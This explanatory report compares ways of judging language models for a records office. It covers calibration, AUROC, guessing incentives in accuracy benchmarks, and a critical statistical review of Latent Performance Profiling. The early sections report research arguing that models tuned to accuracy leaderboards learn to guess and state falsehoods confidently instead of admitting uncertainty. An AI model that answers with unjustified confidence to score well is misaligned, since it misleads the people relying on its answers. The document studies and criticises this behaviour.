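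Some newer models return probabilities over a list of options in a single step, without writing any text. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested 28 of them on a benchmark called MMDM. WeMM-JEV 27B and KnowLine 31B got 76.0% and 75.1% of the single-answer questions right. On 703 other questions, the correct answer was a set of probabilities. In one of these, a checker draws three of nine records, one of which lacks a review stamp, so the chance of drawing the faulty record is one in three. On these 703 questions, the Brier error, here the squared distance from the correct probabilities, was 0.233 for WeMM-JEV and 0.123 for KnowLine. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would have given an error of 0.205, so WeMM-JEV did worse than a model with no information.

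That comparison is less direct than the others because the accuracies and the Brier errors come from different questions, and 628 of the 703 concern scoring by a rubric. An office that needed only the top answer could choose either model. If it acted on the probabilities, for example by sending a supervisor any case with a 30% chance of a missing stamp, KnowLine would be the safer choice.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

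A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but on an accuracy test "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even if it is a random guess at someone's birthday, with odds of 1 in 365. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore end up with models that guess.

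*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. They include MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, IFEval and BBH, which are five of the six tests that the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged. The leaderboard's correction for chance did not remove the incentive to guess, because it subtracted the same baseline whether or not a model had guessed.

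OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. OpenAI chose this pair to make its point, so the table shows how large the difference can be, not how large it usually is.

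One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes scoring a correct answer as 1, an expression of uncertainty as 0 and an error as a negative number. If the penalty for an error is λ, then per 100 questions gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ and o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ. The score for gpt-5-thinking-mini is higher when λ exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04, so an office would prefer o4-mini only if it regarded a wrong answer as almost harmless. With λ = 1, the scores are −4 and −51, and an office would do better using neither model for questions like these.

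The penalty λ also determines when a model should answer. If c is the chance that its answer is right, answering scores c − λ(1 − c) on average, which is positive only when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the threshold is 90%. Model A from the start of this section is exactly at the threshold on every question, so answering all 1,000 scores 900 − 9 × 100 = 0. Model B can answer only the 900 questions it is confident about, which scores 882 − 9 × 18 = 720.

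Models do not apply this rule well on their own. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and let them decline to answer. The models rarely declined, even when the penalty made declining the better choice. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

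Yet all ten models still scored below zero, the score of a program that never answers. Their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 0.84, so the threshold let through many wrong answers. Good discrimination is enough for choosing which tenth of the answers to check, but a fixed threshold like 90% also requires calibration, because answers given with 90% confidence have to be right about 90% of the time.

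Training can target calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers, so that a model loses reward for unjustified confidence. The method improved both accuracy and calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks should also penalize unjustified confidence, because a few extra tests for false statements will have little influence while the dominant leaderboards still reward guessing.

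### Should every benchmark report calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose adding a calibration score to every benchmark result and a calibration column to every major leaderboard. They checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. Adding the scores would take little extra work, since most benchmarks already mark answers as right or wrong and testers would need to add only a confidence for each one. The argument also applies to research, where scientists often rely on unchecked confidence when they use models to judge other models' answers and to select training data. It does not yet cover long, open-ended answers, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as correct or how to compute confidence for them.

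The choice of score matters more than Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's proposal suggests. They motivate calibration with two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors. But flagging errors is discrimination, which AUROC measures. The model that doesn't flag its errors would still get a perfect expected calibration error if it reported 90% confidence in every answer. They acknowledge that a constant guess can achieve this, yet they consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. For an office deciding which answers to check, AUROC is more useful.

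Calibration is also easier to repair. With some marked examples, a tester can use Platt scaling, a simple formula that shifts and stretches a model's confidence to match its results. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested it among ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error of the token-based confidence from 0.39 to 0.28, and the AUROC stayed at 0.84. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10, and the AUROC stayed at 0.68. Platt scaling does not change the order of the confidence scores, so it cannot make a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An office with marked examples should therefore give more weight to discrimination than to calibration when it chooses a model,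 and adjust the calibration afterwards.

Calibration scores also change with the difficulty of the questions, because models' confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. Michael and colleagues found that models gave 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap was wider on LifeEval's hardest questions, where a guess had to fall within one year: average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, which allowed a margin of 20 years, the models were underconfident, at 80.5% against 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

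A calibration score from a public benchmark may not hold for the office's files. If the test questions are easier than the files, a model that looked well calibrated on the test will probably be overconfident on the files. Calibration is also hard to compare between models of different accuracy, because the same test is harder for the weaker model and makes it look more overconfident.

Another worry is that confidence might change with the wording of a prompt. Xia and colleagues tested ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and most methods gave nearly the same confidence each time. These changes were mild, and the questions themselves stayed the same. Saukkoriipi and colleagues reworded the questions and found that Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer 97.3% of the time. In 16 cases, however, one wording produced a correct answer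 and the other an error that could have affected a patient's care.

Xia and colleagues found a bigger problem when they sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence given to answers with different meanings. For seven of the ten methods, including asking the model for a percentage, the confidence barely changed from one answer to another. These methods mostly measured how hard the question looked. The usual scores don't detect this. In the researchers' simulation, an estimator that knew each question's difficulty but ignored the answer had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83.

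If confidence mostly reflects the question, it may carry little information about the particular model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, yes or no, and then tested them on those questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the first was only slightly more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy. In mathematics, some reasoning models were solving the problem before saying whether they could, which made mathematics look like an exception.

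The office therefore shouldn't run two equally accurate models and take the answer from the more confident one. Confidence can still be useful within a single model despite Moran and Whiting's result, because an estimate of difficulty that models share can still separate easy questions from hard ones. They also asked for a yes or no, mostly before the model had attempted an answer, which is a cruder signal than the percentages ConfidenceBench collected afterwards.

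The models' written reasoning contained more information about whether their answers were right than their yes-or-no judgments did. For one model on each benchmark, Moran and Whiting repeated the confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict whether the model would be right. They compared this with a simple classifier that used features of the accompanying reasoning, such as its length and how often it contained words like "maybe" and "wait". On questions about law, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own judgments. The classifier also did better on general knowledge and on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. It has to be trained on marked answers but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

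Much of what accuracy leaves out can therefore be measured from outputs. With a few hundred marked queries of its own, the office could record how often each candidate declines to answer, how often it is wrong when it does answer, and how many errors remain after staff check the least confident tenth of answers. It could also have an expert grade the errors, as Saukkoriipi and colleagues did. An oncologist reviewed the 78 written answers from Llama-3.1-70B that their marking program had rejected, and judged 48 to be clinically significant errors, 15 to be harmless errors and 15 to be correct. At 90% accuracy, however, 300 queries contain only about 30 errors, too few to distinguish candidates whose confidence is similarly reliable. An internal measure could still be useful if it distinguished such candidates, or caught errors that a model makes confidently and repeats every time.

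## What does Latent Performance Profiling measure inside a model?

Latent Performance Profiling describes a model by three numbers that a tester can compute without marking any answers. The entropy floor measures how confident the model gets about the next token. The effective rank and the participation ratio measure how widely its hidden states spread out. Chakraborty and colleagues call these three numbers a latent profile.

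### From 100 texts to a profile

The texts come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses in English. Chakraborty and colleagues take the first 100 examples that are at least 128 tokens long. They cut each text off after 20 tokens, then after 30, and so on up to 150, which gives 14 lengths. They call the piece before the cut a prefix. For each length, the tester:

1. runs the model once on each of the 100 prefixes, without letting it write anything
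2. computes the entropy of the next-token distribution after each prefix and averages the 100 values
3. pools the last layer's hidden states for all the tokens and computes their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together
4. computes the effective rank and the participation ratio from that matrix

The profile keeps the lowest of the 14 average entropies, the highest of the 14 effective ranks and the highest of the 14 participation ratios. If a model's average entropy were 0.25 after 20 tokens, 0.19 after 60 and 0.21 after 150, with nothing lower in between, its entropy floor would be 0.19. The model may have been far more certain on some texts, because the profile averages entropy across texts before taking the lowest value.

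Chakraborty and colleagues chose these extremes to find the point where the model is most confident and the point where its hidden states are most spread out. Because these values are extremes, adding prefix lengths can only lower the minimum or raise the two maximums, so two profiles are comparable only if they use the same lengths.

Profiling a model takes 2–4 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The code is public and runs on open-weight models from Hugging Face, so the records office could profile its whole list in an afternoon.

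### The entropy floor

The entropy formula is the one given earlier, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(1 / log |V|) × Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The result ranges from 0, when the model gives all the probability to one token, to 1, when it gives every token the same probability.

The division affects comparisons between models. An entropy of 3 bits becomes 0.20 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 0.17 with one of 150,000. Developers use vocabularies of different sizes, so a small gap between two models' entropy floors may partly reflect vocabulary size.

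The floor is calculated from token probabilities on unmarked text, as perplexity is, but it does not depend on which token came next. It therefore measures confidence rather than calibration, as Chakraborty and colleagues note.

### Two measures of spread

The other two measures treat each hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the hidden state's vector. One hundred prefixes of 20 tokens give 2,000 points, and 100 prefixes of 150 tokens give up to 15,000.

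The points form a cloud around their average. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, written λ, are the cloud's variances along perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which the cloud is longest. The eigenvalues are all equal if the cloud is round, and the first is much larger than the rest if the cloud is long and thin.

If sᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

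effective rank = (1/K) × exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

participation ratio = (1/K) × (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

K is the number of eigenvalues, which is the smaller of the number of points and the length of the vector. Without the factor 1/K, both formulas give a count of dimensions. For example, both give 50 if 50 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Dividing by K turns the count into a fraction of the available dimensions, between 1/K and 1.

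Four eigenvalues are enough to see how the formulas work:

| Shares of the variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The squared shares in the second row add up to 0.30, so the participation ratio is 1/0.30, or 3.33 dimensions out of 4. The entropy of the same shares is 1.28, and exp(1.28) is about 3.60 dimensions out of 4. In the third row, almost all the variance lies along one direction, so both measures are close to their minimum of 0.25, or 1 dimension out of 4.

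The participation ratio and the effective rank diverge when a cloud has one long direction and many short ones. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. Before the division by K, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank about 63. The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, so the small shares barely affect it, while the effective rank gives them more weight.

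Neither number depends on what the directions represent. A direction that separates legal from medical text counts the same as one that tracks punctuation. The values can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by fixed weights to get its next-token probabilities. An engineer could stretch one direction of the hidden states tenfold and shrink the matching weights tenfold, and every probability would stay the same. Stretching the first direction in the table's second row this way multiplies its variance by 100 and cuts the participation ratio from 0.83 to 0.26. Two models with identical answers to every question could therefore have very different profiles. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a difference in participation ratio between two developers' models doesn't necessarily mean the models work differently.

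### Why the last layer

Chakraborty and colleagues also computed the two spread measures at every layer. In all eight models they tested, both measures were at their minimum, 1/K, in the middle layers, meaning that nearly all the variance lay along a single direction. Both rose again in the final layers. In the Qwen models they also peaked in the first layers, giving the curves an hourglass shape, while in the LLaMA and Mistral models they started low.

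The first token is a likely cause of this bottleneck. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the bottleneck appears when the first token's hidden state becomes extremely large in the middle layers. It also proves that such large values must compress the cloud. For example, suppose 99 hidden states have length 1 and point in varied directions, and one has length 100. That one accounts for about 99% of the variance, so the participation ratio is near its minimum however varied the other 99 are.

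Measurements from the middle layers therefore cannot separate these eight models, so the end of the network is the more useful place to compare them. A milder form of the same problem could occur there, because a few positions in the vector often vary much more than the others. In the last layer, the most variable position accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five accounted for 19%. When Chakraborty and colleagues capped those five at three standard deviations from their mean and recomputed both measures, the ranking of the models did not change.

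### The eight profiles

The eight models are all instruction-tuned. Five are from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The others are LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.2. Chakraborty and colleagues describe most of the profiles in relative terms:

| Model | Entropy floor | Spread of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | high | high |
| Qwen-3B | low | low |
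| Qwen-7B | higher than Mistral-7B's | second-lowest participation ratio |
| Qwen-14B | low | low |
| LLaMA-3B | high | high |
| LLaMA-8B | lower than LLaMA-3B's | lower than LLaMA-3B's |
| Mistral-7B | second lowest | moderate |

Larger models tended to have lower entropy floors. Across the eight models, the correlation between the floor and the logarithm of the parameter count was −0.85, so in a straight-line fit, size accounts for about 72% of the variation in the floor. The correlations for the participation ratio and the effective rank were −0.51 and −0.41, so size accounts for about 26% and 17% of their variation. An office that already knows each model's size will therefore learn less from the entropy floor than the raw differences suggest.

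The case for profiling rests on pairs of models with similar scores but different profiles. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B do about equally well on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but Qwen-3B has a much lower participation ratio and effective rank. LLaMA-3B and LLaMA-8B are 0.2 points apart on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but LLaMA-3B has a higher entropy floor and more widely spread hidden states.

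In both pairs, one model has more than twice as many parameters as the other. For the two LLaMA models, the difference in entropy is in the direction expected from size alone, but the smaller model also comes from a later release. The difference between Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B is harder to attribute to size, because Qwen-3B has the lower participation ratio, while smaller models generally have higher ones. But those two models match only on BBH. On IFEval, Qwen-3B scores 64.7 and Mistral-7B scores 55.0, so a buyer who looked at both benchmarks would already know that they differ.

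LLaMA-3B and Qwen-3B are a better test of the claim because they are about the same size. Chakraborty and colleagues call their accuracy comparable and report differences in both entropy and spread. The accuracy match is loose, though, because one model scores higher on MMLU-Pro and the other on IFEval. At the size relevant to the records office, the study includes Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B. Mistral-7B has a lower entropy floor than Qwen-7B, and Qwen-7B has more compact hidden states, but the study does not identify any two of the three as having equal scores.

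Such gaps show that the models' hidden states form differently shaped clouds on the same texts. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the gaps as different internal strategies or ways of reasoning, but they did not trace how any of the models reached an answer.

### Would another tester get the same ranking?

A latent profile is useful for choosing a model only if the ranking changes little when the procedure changes slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the number of texts, the collection they came from, the prefix lengths and how they summarised the results. They compared rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. With eight models, swapping two adjacent models gives a correlation of 0.98. If the top model fell to seventh place and the six below it each moved up one, the correlation would be 0.50.

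Ten texts are too few for a reliable ranking. Rankings from ten texts correlated with those from 1,000 texts at 0.86 for entropy, 0.57 for effective rank and only 0.05 for the participation ratio. With 100 texts, all three correlations were at least 0.98, but the values could still change. Qwen-14B's participation ratio fell from 0.007 to 0.004 as the sample grew beyond 100 texts.

Statistics explains part of this. As Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show, the usual participation ratio, before any division by K, is biased downwards in small samples. Under some simplifying assumptions,

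1 / measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

where P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of neurons in the sample. A tester who records the whole hidden state has no sampling of neurons to worry about, so the 1/Q term drops out. Suppose the true value is 20 dimensions. With 100 points, the measured value is about 17, and with 10,000 it is almost exactly 20.

Dividing by K has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. With a 10-token prefix, ten texts give 100 points, so K is 100 and the normalised ratio is about 0.17. A thousand texts give 10,000 points, so in a model with 4,000 numbers per vector, K rises to 4,000 and the ratio falls to 0.005, although the model has not changed. A second model with the same 20 dimensions but only 900 numbers per vector would tie with the first at ten texts and score over four times as high at 1,000. This may be why the rankings from ten texts were so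 poor. A low normalised ratio can therefore reflect a long vector as well as a compact cloud.

Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects the first problem. The ordinary calculation is biased because it multiplies some samples by themselves, so their version averages only over products of different samples. On brain recordings and a language model's activations, their estimate stayed the same as the sample size changed. Latent Performance Profiling uses the uncorrected formula, so its values are best compared at a fixed sample size.

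**Text collection and prefix length.** The second check used 100 texts each from Alpaca, from Dolly, another set of instructions and responses, and from WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. It included a 10-token prefix, which the main profiles leave out. The table gives the range of correlations between the collections' rankings, with and without that prefix:

| Measure | With the 10-token prefix | Without it |
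|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.88–1.00 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Participation ratio | 0.67–0.86 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Entropy floor | 0.50–0.93 | 0.76–0.93 |

The effective rank was the most consistent measure across text collections, with LLaMA-3B highest and Qwen-14B lowest on every one. The entropy floor, which is the minimum across prefix lengths, depended heavily on the shortest prefix, because several Qwen models had almost no entropy after the first ten tokens of the Alpaca texts. That can happen if many texts open with the same wording and a model has learned it. The floor then measures how predictable that wording is, and the result depends on a single unusual prefix length.

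Dropping the 10-token prefix is sensible, but it affects which models look confident. An office that ran the method on its own files, many of which begin with the same letterhead or form title, would have to check for the same problem at 20 or 30 tokens.

Taking the mean or median over prefix lengths, instead of the extremes, changed the rankings little for the participation ratio and effective rank, with correlations of 0.95–0.98 against the default ranking. The entropy ranking changed more, with correlations of 0.81–0.83. Taking the *minimum* of the spread measures lowered the correlation to 0.64 for the participation ratio and −0.31 for the effective rank, so models that ranked high by their maximum effective rank tended to rank low by their minimum. This can happen when a model's hidden states are unusually compact at one prefix length and unusually spread out at another. A claim that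 one model has a higher effective rank than another is therefore incomplete without the method used to summarise the values.

When the procedure is kept the same, these rankings are about as repeatable as a buyer could hope for from a four-minute measurement. But repeatability is an easy standard to meet, since vector length is perfectly repeatable too.

### Choosing and monitoring models

Chakraborty and colleagues propose choosing a model whose profile suits the task. For ambiguous user queries, they favour a model with a low entropy floor, such as Mistral-7B. For symbolic patterns, such as continuing a sequence that follows a rule, they favour a model with a low participation ratio, such as Qwen-7B. They suggest Qwen-14B, which scores low on both measures, for general use. They base this advice partly on two synthetic tasks that they designed around the measures.

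The advice on ambiguity is the more doubtful of the two. If a resident who has applied for two permits asks the records office about "the permit", the right response is to ask which one. A low entropy floor means that a model is confident about the next token on ordinary text, but the floor would be the same whether the model confidently asked for clarification or confidently picked the wrong permit. The office also has reason to be cautious about Mistral-7B, because a later version received the lowest level for both factuality and honesty in Amsterdam's tests. Those tests were in Dutch and the profiles are from English texts, so the results do not contradict each other, but the office would be unwise to let the profile override the test results.

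The second proposed use is monitoring. An office could keep computing the three measures after staff start using the chosen model, and treat a change as an early warning. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, rising entropy might mean that the incoming files have become unfamiliar to the model. A sudden jump in effective rank or participation ratio might point to unusual or hostile inputs. Staff could then investigate before errors show up in finished work.

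This use of the measures is a suggestion and has not been tried on a deployed system. In the stability results, the same model's participation ratio differed by up to a factor of three between Alpaca, Dolly and WikiText, so a week with more scanned letters and fewer web forms could set off an alarm when nothing was wrong. The office would first have to record the normal range for each type of file. It would also need to compare batches of equal size, of about 100 texts rather than ten, so that a single bad query could not set off a warning.

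Entropy would be easier to monitor because the tester can compute it for each query from the token probabilities alone. But entropy would not rise if a model misread an unfamiliar form with full confidence.

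## How strong is the evidence that a latent profile predicts behaviour?

Latent profiles should affect the records office's choice only if models with different profiles also perform differently. To look for such a link, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the three measures for the eight models they had profiled with the models' scores on public benchmarks and on two tasks of their own. In a later revision, they added two tasks that other researchers had built.

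The benchmark comparison was inconclusive. The entropy floor, effective rank and participation ratio all correlated negatively with scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and IFEval, so confident models with compact hidden states tended to score higher. The nine correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.75, with seven between −0.65 and −0.75. Only the correlation between the entropy floor and BBH was statistically significant (p = 0.03). If the measures were unrelated to the benchmarks, nine independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about a quarter of the time.

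Chakraborty and colleagues take the loose fit as a sign that benchmarks and profiles carry different information. The fit could equally look loose because eight models are too few to measure it.

### Two tasks designed around the measures

Ambiguous Reasoning gives a model the start of a sentence, two possible endings and a hint. The model has to label the start as ambiguous or not ambiguous and then choose an ending. In one item, the start is "She deposited money at the", the endings are "bank branch" and "river bank", and the hint mentions a muddy shore, so the correct response is "ambiguous" and "river bank". A model's score is the average of its label accuracy and its ending accuracy.

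In Symbolic Pattern Completion, the model sees a sequence such as DYDYDYDYDYDY and has to give the next three symbols, here DYD. Other sequences are mirrored, like ABBA, or step through the alphabet. Both tasks have 100 items, and each prompt includes ten solved examples.

Chakraborty and colleagues expected models with a low entropy floor to do well on the ambiguity task. They expected models with a low participation ratio and effective rank to do well on the pattern task, on the theory that a model that has found the rule behind a sequence needs few dimensions to represent it. The correlations went the way they expected:

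| Task | Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous Reasoning | Entropy floor | −0.79 | −0.96 to −0.19 |
| Symbolic Pattern Completion | Participation ratio | −0.79 | −0.96 to −0.19 |
| Symbolic Pattern Completion | Effective rank | −0.71 | −0.94 to −0.01 |

The intervals come from the standard method, which converts a correlation r to z = atanh(r), with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = −0.79 and eight models, z is −1.07 and the standard error is 0.45. The interval for z is therefore −1.95 to −0.19, which converts back to a correlation between −0.96 and −0.19. Across that range, the entropy floor could account for between 4% and 92% of the variation in ambiguity scores.

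With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The task correlations are just strong enough to be significant and most of the benchmark correlations just miss significance, but the two sets are nearly equal in strength. They give no good reason to think that the profile fits the purpose-built tasks better than it fits ordinary benchmarks.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the eight models as independent. Five are Qwen2.5 models, which share a developer and much of their training. If something about that training made models both compact and good at patterns, the five would count as one piece of evidence.

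The choice of prefix lengths adds further uncertainty. When Chakraborty and colleagues computed the entropy floor with different sets of lengths, using the same models and task scores, its correlation with the ambiguity score ranged from −0.44 to −0.87. At −0.44, the p-value is about 0.28 and the interval includes zero. The published −0.79 comes from lengths of 20 to 150 tokens, a reasonable choice, but another tester could reasonably have chosen other lengths and found no significant link.

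Chakraborty and colleagues found that scores on the two tasks were largely unrelated, which does favour the design. If a single general factor such as model size had driven both sets of scores, the same models would have led on both tasks.

### What the ambiguity task tests

The ambiguity task's 100 items consist of 20 distinct items repeated five times. Repeating a question adds little information about a model, so the scores are less precise than they look. At 80% accuracy, 100 separate questions give a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 20 give about 9. The correlation of −0.79 is therefore based on 20 sentences, and another 20 might have ordered the models differently. Imprecise scores usually weaken a correlation, though, so the repetition does not suggest that −0.79 is too strong.

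Two of the eight models scored at chance. Their scores don't show how they handle ambiguity, because a model that ignored the question would do as well. These two models can still strongly affect the correlation. Suppose the score and the entropy floor were uncorrelated among the other six models, and the two at chance had floors three standard deviations above the six's average and scores three standard deviations below it. The correlation across all eight would be −0.69. Much of the published correlation could therefore come from the difference between models that can do the task and models that can't.

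A more basic problem is that the hint, "The muddy shore was slippery after the rain", points to the river bank even without the start of the sentence. The second half of the task is therefore closer to matching related words than to resolving an ambiguity. The item is also odd as English, because most people would say that someone who deposits money does so at a bank branch, and a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong.

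Chakraborty and colleagues describe the task as a test of whether a model stays uncertain before the hint and becomes confident after it. The profile includes neither measure, because its entropy floor comes from ordinary instruction texts. A more direct test would measure the entropy of each model's predictions on the ambiguous sentences before and after the hint, and check whether a large drop goes with a correct answer.

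The records office needs a model that notices when a resident's question could refer to two permits and asks which one. Only the label half of the task comes close to testing this, and there the model is explicitly told to judge whether the sentence is ambiguous, an instruction that residents' letters don't include.

### What the pattern task tests

The ten solved examples in each pattern prompt come from the same file as the test items. If the sampling did not exclude the item under test, about one prompt in ten would contain its own answer. Even when a prompt doesn't contain the answer, one of its examples may follow the same rule as the test item. A model can then score well by copying from the prompt rather than working out the rule. Solved examples generally raised scores on the pattern task, but their effect on the ambiguity task varied by model.

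The scoring also ignores the order of the symbols. It counts how many of the right symbols appear in the answer, so a model that continues DYDYDYDYDYDY with DDY gets the same full marks as one that writes DYD. A model could therefore score well by noticing which symbols appear in the sequence and roughly how often, without working out their order.

These flaws would not obviously create a spurious correlation with the participation ratio, but they make any correlation harder to interpret. If compact models do better on this test, they may be better at finding rules, at copying from examples, or at writing exactly three symbols when told to. Scoring exact matches and taking the examples from a separate file would be easy changes that would help to tell these explanations apart.

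### Checks on other people's tasks

A researcher who designs both a measure and the task that validates it can accidentally build in a link between them. Chakraborty and colleagues addressed this in the revision by adding TruthfulQA and Dyck-languages. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a misconception. In Dyck-languages, one of the BBH tasks, the model must close a sequence of brackets in the right order, so "[ ( {" needs "} ) ]".

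Models with a lower entropy floor were more accurate on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with a Spearman correlation of −0.80 (p = 0.017). Models with a lower effective rank did better on the brackets, at −0.69 (p = 0.058).

Larger models also tend to have lower entropy floors and to answer more questions correctly, so size could produce the TruthfulQA result without any direct link between confidence and truthfulness. A partial correlation estimates what remains when size is held constant. If x is the entropy floor, y the accuracy and s the logarithm of the parameter count, then

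r(x, y | s) = (r(x, y) − r(x, s) r(y, s)) / √((1 − r(x, s)²)(1 − r(y, s)²))

For example, suppose size correlates at −0.85 with the floor and at 0.85 with accuracy. Controlling for size then shrinks a raw correlation of −0.80 between floor and accuracy to (−0.80 + 0.72) / 0.28, or about −0.28. With size held constant, the actual TruthfulQA correlation fell from −0.80 to −0.29 (p = 0.48), and the bracket correlation fell from −0.69 to −0.55 (p = 0.16). Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate either result from a general effect of scale.

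They also had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rate each model's written answers to 40 TruthfulQA questions without being told which model wrote them. Models with lower entropy floors tended to get higher reliability ratings (a correlation of −0.73) and make fewer false statements (a correlation of 0.72 between the floor and the rate of false statements). The first result therefore did not depend on the multiple-choice format. But the questions come from the same benchmark, and we would expect larger models to get better ratings too, so these ratings don't separate the effect of the entropy floor from that of model size.

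The judge also regraded 40 of each model's ambiguity answers. Its ranking of the eight models was close to the automatic one, with a correlation of 0.93, but it scored every model lower, by 0.05 to 0.29. Part of the gap may arise because the automatic score gives half its weight to the label "ambiguous", while the judge looked only at the choice of ending. The regrading supports the order of the models on this task, but it used the same items and hints.

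An office choosing among models of about seven billion parameters is comparing models of similar size, so the relevant estimate of the link between the entropy floor and truthfulness is −0.29 rather than −0.80. That estimate comes from eight models and is compatible with no link.

### The result that survives the size control

The pattern task, by contrast, had a correlation of −0.82 with effective rank (p = 0.013) and −0.90 with the participation ratio (p = 0.003) when size was held constant. These p-values match those from a test that does not account for size as an extra variable. Accounting for it raises them to about 0.02 and 0.006, which are still low.

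Controlling for model size can leave a correlation just as strong, or make it stronger, when size is related to the measure but hardly related to the task. The participation ratio correlates with size at −0.51. If pattern scores were unrelated to size, a raw correlation of −0.79 would become −0.79 / √(1 − 0.26), or about −0.92, because controlling for size removes variation in the participation ratio that is unrelated to the task.

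The association also held when Chakraborty and colleagues measured the spread differently. Using only 100-token prefixes and a sample of 2,048 hidden states, they found raw Spearman correlations with the pattern score of −0.76 for effective rank and −0.69 for the participation ratio. These correlations did not change when they capped the most variable positions in the vector.

This is the best evidence that a latent profile contains information about behaviour that a buyer couldn't get from the parameter count. An approximate 95% interval for the −0.90 runs from −0.99 to −0.46, and even the weakest value in that range would be useful to know. Controlling for size should also remove much of the effect of vector length, which lowers the normalised ratio in larger models.

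The control does not account for model family. Five of the eight models are Qwen models, so a family's training data could explain both the compactness and the pattern scores, and eight models are too few to adjust for family and size together. The link has also not been shown to extend beyond the task Chakraborty and colleagues designed. For bracket completion, the most similar outside task, the partial correlation of −0.55 is in the same direction, but its interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.35, which includes zero.

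The office has little need for a model that can continue DYDYDY, but it might need one for related work, such as filling in a missing case number in a numbered series or keeping a fixed layout across a hundred summaries. If so, it could test the candidates on 50 real examples in less time than it would take to establish that the participation ratio predicts the result.

### What changed in the revision

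The paper's first version called the profiles "scale-independent". The current version drops that description, reports that the entropy floor depends heavily on model size, and makes the narrower claim that the profiles distinguish models of similar size.

The interpretation of the entropy floor also changed. The earlier text treated a low floor as a sign of good calibration and recommended low-entropy models where confident errors would be dangerous. The revision states that the floor measures confidence, not calibration, but it still describes the models by their "calibration-compression trade-off". A reader who took that phrase literally could choose the most confident model, believing it was the best calibrated.

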